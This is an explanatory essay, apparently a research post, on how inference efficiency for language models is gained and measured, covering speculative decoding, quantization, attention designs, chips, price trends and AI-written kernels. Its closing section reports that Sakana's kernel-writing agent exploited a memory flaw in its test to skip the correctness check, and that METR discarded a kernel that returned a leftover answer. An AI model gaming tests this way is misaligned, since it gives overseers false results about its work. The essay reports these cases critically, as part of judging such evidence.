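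But checking uses the same idle arithmetic capacity as batching. With 250 users the chip has none left, so checking five tokens for each of them takes 25 milliseconds instead of 5. *SPIRe*, a paper from the chip company MatX, gives a formula for the effect on throughput: tokens per round, divided by the time a round takes relative to an ordinary step. The result is 2.7 for the single user but 0.64 for the full batch, which means speculation would cut the batch's total output by more than a third. Speculation helps more when contexts are long, because one reading of each user's cache can then serve several tokens.

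Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 between models in Meta's Llama series. At a rate of 0.8, his model predicts that Llama 3.1 405B would run about twice as fast at the same cost per token. Developers have since built the drafting into the large model. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes extra layers that guess the next few tokens. In the developers' test, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 tokens per round, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For the later GLM-5.2, SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports a rise from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens per round in a separate test by Z.ai.

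### Methods that change the model

Other methods save more by running a different calculation. Whoever uses one has to check that the new model can still do the work.

Using lower-precision numbers is the simplest case. Cutting each weight from one byte to half a byte halves the reading time in the example, so a single user gets 400 tokens a second. Many chips also do arithmetic faster on smaller numbers; the H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Real models speed up less, because the delays between chips stay the same, and most of the benefit is lower cost. In Erdil's model, as the weights of Llama 3 70B shrink from 16 to 8 to 4 bits, its speed rises from 83 to 99 to 122 tokens a second, the cost per million tokens falls from $0.70 to $0.37 to $0.23, and the number of chips needed falls from 13 to 7 to 4. The savings are largest when smaller weights let a model fit on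 a single chip or machine that was previously just too small.

Rounding the weights makes the model slightly less accurate. The loss is usually small at 8 bits and becomes more noticeable with fewer bits. Developers can choose a different precision for each part of the system. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the company runs that model with 8-bit weights and a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit formats for the cache.

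A mixture-of-experts model reduces arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights but uses 18 billion for any one token, so it needs slightly less arithmetic than the imaginary 20-billion-weight model. The saving on memory reads is less reliable because different users' tokens go to different experts. If a model uses one expert in 16 at random, a batch of 10 users will need about half of the experts and a batch of 100 will need nearly all of them. At one byte per weight, the chips running GLM-5.3-Flash then have to read 320 gigabytes at each step, and it takes about 4,400 users to keep their arithmetic units busy, instead of 250. This design therefore benefits companies with a lot of traffic much more than someone running a private copy for a handful of agents.

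Attention offers larger savings when the text is long. In full attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the computation for a whole prompt grows with the square of its length. DeepSeek-V3 uses full attention but compresses the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. This requires several times as much attention arithmetic during decoding, which is worthwhile on chips with spare computing capacity. However, Erdil found that with this design, arithmetic often becomes the bottleneck at only 10,000 tokens of context.

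Sparse attention uses an indexer, a small component that needs little compute, to pick out the earlier tokens that matter, and ignores the rest. GLM-5.2's indexer picks 2,048 of them. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. Many models now mix types of attention. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* describes two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, that use three linear layers for every full-attention layer. This cuts the part of the computation that grows with the square of the context length to a quarter.

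GLM-5.3-Flash combines sparse and linear attention. Z.ai calculates that each layer needs 3.0 times less attention computation and a 4.4 times smaller KV cache than in GLM-5.3. In the example with 250 users and 10,000 tokens each, this smaller cache would reduce the step from 67.5 milliseconds to about 19 and raise output from 3,700 tokens a second to 13,100. The model also has 45 layers, compared with 92 in the similarly sized GLM-4.5. Fewer layers mean fewer rounds of communication, and Erdil's analysis suggests that the number of layers affects speed more than their width does.

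*GLM-5* contains some of the better evidence on how much quality models lose when their attention uses less compute. The developers took a smaller model, GLM-9B, replaced full attention in half of its layers and trained it further on 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the original scored 75.3 with 128,000 tokens of context. A version in which every second layer attended only to a window of recent tokens scored 44.9. Searching for the best layers to restrict raised the score to 69.6, and two versions of linear attention scored 64.0 and 67.0. All of these versions were converted from a finished model, and a model trained with linear attention from the start may well lose less.

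Sparse attention did better. With it, a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost 0.35 points at the same length after full training and improved slightly at several shorter lengths. The developers call the method "lossless by construction", which seems too strong because an indexer can fail to select a token that turns out to matter. When they compared two long-context versions of GLM-5's base model, the sparse one scored 6.3 points higher on one question-answering test and 3.3 points lower on another.

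Distillation shrinks the whole model. A student with 2 billion weights would run ten times as fast as the 20-billion-weight model in the example, for one user or for a full batch. The speedup is smaller on large systems, though the cost still falls a lot. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of a dense model's size, so a model a tenth as large is only about three times as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this closely. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The loss in quality from distillation depends on the task, and a small model that handles routine code well can still fail at research its teacher could do.

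### Methods that change the hardware

The example's speed for a single user depends directly on memory bandwidth, so faster memory would speed it up. Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory stacks beside the processor. Groq, a chip company, keeps them in memory on the processor itself, which gives up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with the H100's 3.3. But each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so the 20-gigabyte model would need 87 of them, and the chips would have to communicate with each other. When Erdil compared the services, Groq was usually only two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based one, despite having 24 times the bandwidth. This fits his model, in which speed rises only with about the cube root of bandwidth once a system is spread over the best number of chips.

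Cerebras, another chip company, avoids some of the communication by making a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. OpenAI used these chips in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that it said could write more than 1,000 tokens a second. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the chip accounts for only part of its speed. OpenAI has since designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which is also meant to reduce data movement.

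Ordinary chips are also improving. Over the three generations of Nvidia chips that Erdil compared, each new generation was about 25 per cent faster at the same cost per token, with half as many chips. Chips with on-chip memory suit a narrower range of models, so a company that fills a data centre with them risks finding that its next model doesn't fit.

### Exchanging throughput for speed

An operator can run a model faster by serving fewer users on the same hardware, and the size of that gain matters a lot for the speed argument about an intelligence explosion. An estimate repeated in forum debates on the subject is that cutting throughput by a factor of *k* increases speed by a factor of *k*².

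Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like?* (2023) puts human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, and forecasts that models in 2030 will run about five times as fast. An operator could then speed a model up by another factor of 25, to 125 times human speed, by accepting a fivefold loss of throughput. The model would do a day's human thinking in under 12 minutes. In general, the operator could replace *k*³ copies of the model with one copy that is *k*² times as fast.

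Steinhardt had worked out the reasoning in his 2022 article. A model's matrices are large enough to cut into blocks, with each chip handling one block for a batch of users. Suppose the blocks are just large enough that reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic. If the operator halves the height and width of each block, which takes four times as many chips, and halves the number of users in the batch, each chip has a quarter as many weights to read and an eighth as much arithmetic. Reading now takes longer than the arithmetic and determines the step time, so each step takes a quarter as long and the arithmetic units are idle for half of it. The operator gets four times the speed at half the throughput per chip, and this reasoning sets no limit on repeating the halving.

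In practice, the fixed delay in each round of communication prevents this. Steinhardt mentioned the delay but set it aside. By his figures for Nvidia's A100 chip, a matrix multiplication took 4 to 5 microseconds, including about 1.5 of delay. If the total is 4.5, only 3 microseconds of it can shrink. Setting *k* to 2 then makes the multiplication 2 times as fast instead of 4, and setting it to 5 makes it 2.8 times as fast instead of 25.

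Steinhardt also estimated that the Chinchilla model could write 1,400 tokens a second. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* quotes his later correction, in which he said the final numbers could be wrong by up to a factor of ten. It also gives the best published speed for PaLM 540B, a much larger model, as about 34 tokens a second.

Erdil credits Steinhardt with the observation and agrees that without these delays an operator could keep quadrupling speed for every doubling of cost. But in his model, combining results takes longer as more chips take part, so beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the system down. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, the simpler version of the model gives a maximum speed of 234 tokens a second, reached with 26 chips, however much the operator spends.

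Measurements from 2026 suggest that throughput falls much more at the fastest speeds than the square rule predicts. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the Nvidia systems used for comparison kept only about 1 per cent of their peak throughput per kilowatt at their fastest setting, on all three models tested. On DeepSeek R1, that setting gave each user 169 tokens a second. If the square rule held over the whole range, the same system at peak throughput would have given each user one token a minute, which is too slow for anyone to run as a service. The tradeoff is worst at the very end of the curve, so moderate increases in speed should reduce throughput much less.

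AI companies now sell such increases. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists output at $150 per million tokens for prompts of ordinary length, against $25 at standard speed. By the square rule, this speedup should have cost about 1.6 times as much. Customers paid six times as much, so speed rose roughly with the square root of the price instead of its square.

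The fast price may not reflect what the extra speed costs to provide, because Anthropic was short of chips and may have charged what impatient customers would pay. Willison's *Claude* (2026) noted that Anthropic halved the fast price until 16 February. Even at the discounted price, three times the standard one, speed rose by less than the price did. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed the fast output price as $40 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are different models, so the fall in price since February doesn't show that the trade of money for speed has improved.

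Unlike Codex-Spark, fast mode uses the same model as the standard service. Anthropic describes it only as "a faster inference configuration", which could mean smaller batches or spreading the model over more chips. Fast mode generates tokens faster but does little to shorten the time to the first one, which suggests that the changes are mostly in decode. The two speeds keep separate caches, so a customer who switches to fast mode halfway through a conversation pays the full fast-mode price for the model to reread the conversation so far.

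Steinhardt's forecast of 125 times human speed would be about 1,040 tokens a second. According to OpenAI, Codex-Spark has already come close to or passed that speed, four years early, though it is a smaller model and runs on an unusual chip. Steinhardt warned against thinking of a fast model as a sped-up person, because its mix of skills differs from a person's.

An agent also spends time on work that faster inference doesn't speed up, such as running tests. Suppose each step takes a minute, with 40 seconds spent writing and 20 running tests. Fast mode cuts the writing to 16 seconds, making it 2.5 times as fast, but the whole step becomes only 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic recommends the standard speed for long autonomous tasks, which make up most of research agents' work. A company with a fixed stock of chips would probably run most of its agents in large, slow batches and use the fast settings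 only for the few whose results the others are waiting for.

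## Measuring the size of a gain and where it came from

To estimate how many more research agents an AI company can run on the chips it already owns, we need to know how much less inference compute it now takes to reach a fixed score on a fixed task. Companies keep most of their compute use private but publish their prices, so nearly all the public evidence consists of prices. When the price of using a model halves, the compute required may not have halved, so estimating the change in compute from prices takes further analysis.

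### The parts of a price

The price of a task is the product of four numbers: the tokens it takes, the compute per token, the cost of a unit of compute, and the markup (price divided by cost). Only the first two belong to the target. Say a task costs the company 50 cents to run and sells for $1. If the company cuts the price to 50 cents to keep up with a rival, it can't run any more agents than before. If its engineers instead halve the compute per token and it keeps the same markup, the price also falls to 50 cents, but the company can run twice as many agents on the same chips. If it buys chips that give twice the compute per dollar, it can run more agents for the same money, but not on the chips it already had.

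Competition moves prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. That looks more like a price war than three simultaneous engineering advances.

Shorter answers save compute if the score stays the same, but a price per token doesn't reflect changes in answer length. Anthropic cut the price of writing to the cache by 75 per cent between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the price list alone would have suggested a smaller bill. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $3.69 per task for the newer model against $3.14 for the older one, because the newer model's answers and reasoning cost much more. The comparison doesn't hold the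 score fixed, so it can't establish whether efficiency rose or fell.

Tuning to the benchmark is harder to spot. If a developer trains a small model on questions much like those in the test, it matches a larger model's score and the price of reaching that score drops. But the small model may still do worse than the larger one as a research agent.

### Published rates

PYMNTS cites a Stanford report in which the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. In 2025, Epoch AI compared token prices from 2023 onwards at equal benchmark performance. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that, if the trends held, any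 existing AI capability would soon be very cheap.

Coding tests gave similar results. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* used WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Reaching the performance of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents with that model and later about 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B. A cost that halves every two months falls 64-fold in a year.

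Rates like these can come from very few models. An Epoch AI newsletter article on training efficiency gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over 12 months, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold a year. The same thing can happen with inference prices when a cheap model appears soon after an expensive one.

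Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked with more models and counted tokens as well as token prices. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the tokens each model had used on a benchmark, and fitted this equation:

log(cost of the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient *c* gives the change in cost over a year for models with the same score. The researchers used the cheapest provider of each model, partly so that customers paying extra for speed wouldn't distort the results. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and 11.7-fold a year for OTIS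 Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. They estimated a 4.7-fold annual fall for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, but with only 13 data points, the 90 per cent interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

The best-known recent figure is larger, with costs falling about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises an Epoch AI report that tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks since 2023. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. The most striking case is GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent for 30 cents a question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. That 725-fold fall, more than 80-fold a year,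 is far from typical even of the report's own data. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, explains that the score is scaled so that random guessing earns zero, which means a score of 75 per cent requires 81.25 per cent of answers to be correct.

Zhu built a price index for AI of the kind statistical agencies use for computers. It covers January 2025 to July 2026 and uses the posted token prices of all the models in the sample, rather than only the cheapest. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and then estimated how price varies with capability and month:

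log(price per token) = *α* + *β* × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a given level of capability. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, but the models also became more capable. Judging by how much list prices rise with capability, that gain alone would have raised the average by 0.58 a year. The price of a given level of capability therefore fell by the difference, 0.51 a year, or about 40 per cent (1.7-fold). When Zhu followed each model's own price over time, the fall was only 7 per cent.

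*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also found that token prices fell fairly slowly within groups of similarly priced models, taking 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Measurement | Quantity compared | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 study | Price per token at equal benchmark performance | From 2023 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at equal score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (science), 11.7-fold (mathematics) |
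| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question of the cheapest model at each score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | Price per token across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, same models | Price per token of each model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Du | Price per token within a price tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

### Why the rates differ

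Much of the spread comes from the choice of models. Roodman and Bye describe the savings of a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every month, which few real customers do. Gundlach and colleagues' results are just as sensitive to the choice. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year in their main sample but only 1.2-fold when they included every open model. They suggest that progress looks slower in the wider sample because developers design many models for other goals, such as low latency. They consider the main sample more relevant because cost-conscious customers will usually choose the cheapest model at a given level of performance. A laboratory choosing a model for thousands of research agents would probably do the same. But selecting models by their scores on a test and then measuring progress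 on the same test will exaggerate progress somewhat, since some of the models scored well through luck or tuning.

The measured fall in cost also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a newly reached score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so a study that covers many newly reached scores will report a faster average decline. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for being first, though Pplware notes that the report didn't test this.

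Counting the tokens a model uses usually makes the measured fall in price smaller. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per question. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than those in Epoch AI's 2025 study. They also cite their later starting date and larger sample.

It doesn't explain why Zhu's rate per token is so much lower than Epoch AI's 2026 rate per question, and neither does his use of all models. When he followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. His data cover a shorter and more recent period, and he measured capability across many tests. He also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any decline, but he took his token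 counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 and applied them to all the earlier months. The counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that they can't test Epoch AI's result, so the disagreement remains open.

Zhu's work gives some idea of how much suspect benchmarks can matter. He used ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones, and could check nine of them for unexpectedly high scores by newer models. Six showed a pattern consistent with the questions having leaked into the newer models' training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the annual fall from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold under one of his standard corrections for measurement error. The Epoch AI newsletter's author is less worried about this problem in training efficiency, since models do carry over some of what they learn to real work,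 but couldn't quantify the bias.

### From a price fall to a software gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate software from the other causes of falling prices. They used open-weight models to limit the effect of markups, because a host that charges much more than its costs will lose customers to another host running the same model. They then divided the 4.60-fold annual fall in price on GPQA Diamond by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. The result, which they call algorithmic progress, was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The mathematics problems gave almost the same result, 3.28. When they included all open models instead of only the selected ones, the GPQA Diamond figure was 0.85, which would mean that software had become slightly less efficient, although the interval includes a modest improvement.

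The hardware adjustment is also uncertain. The factor of 1.43 assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). But the title of the cited Epoch AI analysis refers to performance per dollar improving by around 30 per cent, which would make the factor 1.3 and the software gain 3.54. This difference is small compared with the width of the interval.

A larger problem is that arithmetic per dollar is a poor measure of hardware for inference, because memory and communication between chips often limit the speed. Epoch AI has since developed an index that includes both. According to its *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agents per unit of arithmetic therefore grew about 1.8-fold. Assuming chips improved in the same way during the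 period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the hardware factor would be about 1.3 × 1.8, or 2.3, and the software gain would drop to 2.0-fold.

The same procedure works for Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, but those prices include closed models, whose markups are mostly unknown. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have made large losses with investors' money, so prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidise their users. He expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses included. The table shows how much this could matter, using invented markups and rough guesses at the hardware factors based on the figures above.

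| | Most of the fall is not software | Middle case | Most of the fall is software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fall in price at a fixed score | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Cheaper hardware (assumed) | 2.3 | 1.43 | 1.3 |
| Markup at start and end of year (assumed) | 2.0 to 0.8 | 3.0 to 2.0 | No change |
| Fall due to markup | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Left for software | 2.3 | 6.1 | 10 |

In the middle case, the gain is 13 ÷ (1.43 × 1.5), or about 6.1. If the cheap models owe part of their scores to tuning, and matching the old model on fresh questions takes a model that needs twice the compute, the real gain is 3.0. If the models also use two-thirds as many tokens per answer, the shorter answers account for a factor of 1.5, and compute per token has only halved. A company should count both factors when working out how many agents it can run, but someone studying kernels is interested only in the drop in compute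 per token.

*Measuring the AI Economy* adds little independent support for the middle case, although its estimates imply a similar gain. It estimates that raw computing capacity in the United States grew by more than 200 per cent a year, and AI output adjusted for quality by more than 2,000 per cent. These are roughly threefold and 21-fold increases, so output per unit of computing capacity rose about sevenfold a year. But the quality adjustment uses prices at fixed levels of performance and estimates of algorithmic progress, so it largely repeats the evidence already in the table.

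A gain that depends on both hardware and software is also easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that buys chips able to handle lower-precision numbers, and whose engineers then get the model to run at that precision without losing much quality. The price falls by a factor of 1.3. The saving required both the chips and the engineering, so an analyst could reasonably credit it to either. But an analyst who credits each with a factor of 1.3 will report a total gain of about 1.7, when the actual gain was 1.3.

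Even a perfect estimate of the software gain applies only to a level of performance that models have already reached. But a laboratory usually wants its best model to do its research. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. A 3.2-fold software gain lets a company run 3.2 times as many agents of last year's quality, but if it upgrades them all to this year's best model, it may be able to run fewer than it did last year.

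### How much comes from better large models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the threefold annual gain is about right but comes mostly from distillation, in which small models are trained to imitate larger ones. He argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that as the largest models improve, the small models improve too and soon reach scores that used to require a large model. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls, even if nobody has found a better way to run a model of a given size.

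A reader objected in the comments that distillation should produce only a one-time gain. When developers first adopt it, small models become much better than they would have been. After that, the small version of each new model should improve by about as much as the large one, unless the distillation method itself gets better, which would be an improvement in algorithms.

Byrnes replied that the relevant comparison is between small models from different years. Distilling Claude Opus 4.5 into a model with 50 billion weights should give a better result than distilling the older Opus 3.5 into a model of the same size. Alternatively, a 40-billion-weight model distilled from Opus 4.5 could match a 100-billion-weight model distilled from Opus 3.5. The reader accepted that gains at a fixed model size would then mostly reflect better data, but still wanted to count some kinds of synthetic training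 data as algorithmic progress.

The objection and the reply can both be true. Imagine that a company's best model scores 70 and costs $1 a task, while its small model scores 60 and costs 10 cents. A year later, the best model scores 80 and the small one 70, at the same prices. The gap is still 10 points, so distillation has become no more effective. But a score of 70 now costs 10 cents instead of $1, so a researcher studying prices would report a tenfold efficiency gain. If the best model still scores 80 the year after, the small model stays at 70 and the price of that score stops falling.

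Several of the measurements fit Byrnes's account. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) found that new models were the main source of lower costs, and that common techniques, such as taking a vote among a model's repeated answers, rarely justified their expense. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the sample. He attributes 43 per cent of September's decline to GPT-5 nano and 21 per cent to GPT-5 mini, both small versions of a larger model. But about a third of February's came from DeepSeek-R1, itself a leading reasoning model. The rapid fall in price just after a model first reaches a new score fits distillation and premium pricing about equally well.

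Nobody has measured distillation's share directly. Gundlach and colleagues include it in their definition of algorithmic progress, together with better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so we can't separate its share from the rest of their 3.22. Byrnes says he wrote his post quickly and has no experience training language models. He probably has the main mechanism right, since small models keep reaching scores that once needed large ones, but his "mostly" is a guess.

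If he is right, much of the measured gain in inference efficiency depends on progress in capability and is not a separate source of growth. A model of AI research that uses an annual rate of 3.22 and adds another rate for improving capabilities will count some progress twice. The additional agents are real, but further gains would need better large models, and efficiency figures tend to leave out the compute used to train them. The Epoch AI newsletter cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the teacher's own training.

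List prices are an even worse guide to faster kernels. A faster kernel leaves the model unchanged, so any saving that reached customers would appear as a lower price for an existing model. Those prices hardly move. Zhu found a fall of 7 per cent a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose price had changed. Engineers may still have made kernels faster without the company passing the savings on. Byrnes guesses that engineering on a fixed model and set of chips could bring a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3-fold many months later, with a ceiling in each case.

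To measure the gain, the company must run the same model on the same chips before and after the change, with the same mix of requests and the same speed for each user, and check that the answers are still as good. The speedup of the whole system matters more than that of an individual kernel. If a new kernel is three times as fast but the old one took only 30 per cent of the running time, the job now takes 80 per cent as long as before. A company with 30,000 agents limited only by inference could then run 37,500, not 90,000.

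## Checking how much of the gain the AI produced

The company in the last example gained room for 7,500 more agents. Even if a coding agent wrote the new kernel, AI may not deserve all the credit. An engineer may have noticed that the old kernel was slow, assigned the agent to improve it, written the test that the new version had to pass and rejected the first three attempts. The engineer might also have written much the same kernel alone a week later, in which case the AI gave the company the extra capacity a week sooner.

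Cunningham and colleagues list, as one of the biggest unknowns about recursive self-improvement, what share of technical advances AI produces, and they ask AI companies to measure it. For now the evidence is a handful of cases, and in most of them the company that built the AI also measured its contribution.

### Why this work suits AI

A computer can test a new kernel without human help by running the old and new versions on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. An agent can therefore try hundreds of versions and keep the fastest one that gives the right answers. Feedback on other AI research is often slow and expensive. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, says a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it is clear how a new training algorithm affects a leading model.

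The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in May 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), two versions of the company's Gemini model propose changes to a program, a faster one that supplies a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one that supplies better ideas. An automatic evaluator compiles and scores each new program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores enter a database, which the system uses to write its next prompts. The system also keeps some variety in the database, for example in program length, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

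People supply the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. Evaluators for kernels are easier to design, because the old kernel already defines the correct output and the goal is to compute it faster.

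When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it had already been using one of the system's discoveries for over a year. The discovery was a short rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly idle, and according to VentureBeat, the rule puts this stranded capacity to use. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is a lot of machines, but the same percentage gain would let a company with 30,000 agents run only 210 more.

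AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made an important Gemini kernel 23 per cent faster than the rules that experts had designed for the job, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A standard formula connects the two figures. If part of a program takes a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes this many times as fast:

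1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

With *s* at 1.23 and a 1 per cent saving in time, *p* is about 0.05, so the kernel took around 5 per cent of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 per cent. This result is more directly relevant to inference, but Google DeepMind doesn't report the effect on a whole model. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, the TPUs, and chip designers checked the change before putting it into an upcoming generation.

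For a feedback loop, the time AlphaEvolve saved may matter more than these percentages. Google DeepMind says optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve has since moved into regular production use, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, in its summary of the company's 2026 update. It has worked on more TPU circuits and cut redundant writes in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent.

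### Easy baselines and faulty tests

Google compared AlphaEvolve's matrix kernel with code that experts had already tuned, but public tests often use baselines that are easier to beat. In KernelBench, a benchmark of 270 tasks, an agent gets a plain program written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and must write a faster one that behaves the same way.

The best result in the original KernelBench tests was an average speed-up of 1.05 times, from agents that spent less than $1 per task. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports a test in which researchers gave the same three models more help. Their program ran eight attempts at a time, used the faster results as starting points for new attempts and continued for up to 300 attempts per task. The average speed-up rose to 1.81 times, and to 2.01 when they added OpenAI's newer o3-mini and took the best result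 for each task. METR attributes most of the improvement to the new program and better prompts, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote them. The project took about four engineer-weeks.

The scoring was a little generous. When every attempt at a task ran slower than the original code, the researchers counted the original, so no task could score below 1. An engineer would sensibly keep the original too, but this rule lets random variation in timing raise the average more easily than lower it.

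METR warned against concluding that agents could replace kernel engineers. Each of its tasks ran on a single chip with inputs of fixed size. The agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as the best public kernels, and they failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR estimated that leading companies spend about five engineer-years on inference for each new model design, around 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

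Later models score higher. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that in tests by Zhipu AI (Z.ai), Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 4.2-times speedup on KernelBench's third level and GLM-5.1 reached 3.6. We can't use these figures to calculate the rate of progress since METR's study, because that study averaged over several levels and left out flawed tasks.

Some of the original tasks were also too small to time properly. One took 13 microseconds, and Erdil estimates that starting a kernel takes about 4 microseconds, nearly a third of that time. An agent could therefore get a good score by trimming the start-up delay without improving the calculation. In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the same task uses much more data and takes 6,970 microseconds, so the delay is negligible.

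In February 2025, the month of METR's study, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced much larger speed-ups. It said its AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia chips, had improved 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times as fast. A 50-fold gain can be genuine if the starting program is wasteful enough. One of Sakana's examples was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a program that skips the zeros does a thousandth of the multiplications.

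But some of Sakana's headline results were false. People who tried the kernels soon found that they didn't deliver the advertised speed, and the company acknowledged that its agent had exploited a flaw in the test. The flaw, which was in how the test handled memory, let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

METR had removed a suspiciously fast result of this kind from its own study. The kernel had allocated new memory for its answer and apparently received the block that the reference program had just used, with the correct answer still in it. It could then return that answer without calculating anything. This can happen without an agent intending to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a broken kernel if the test can't detect that it's broken.

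### AI at work on real inference systems

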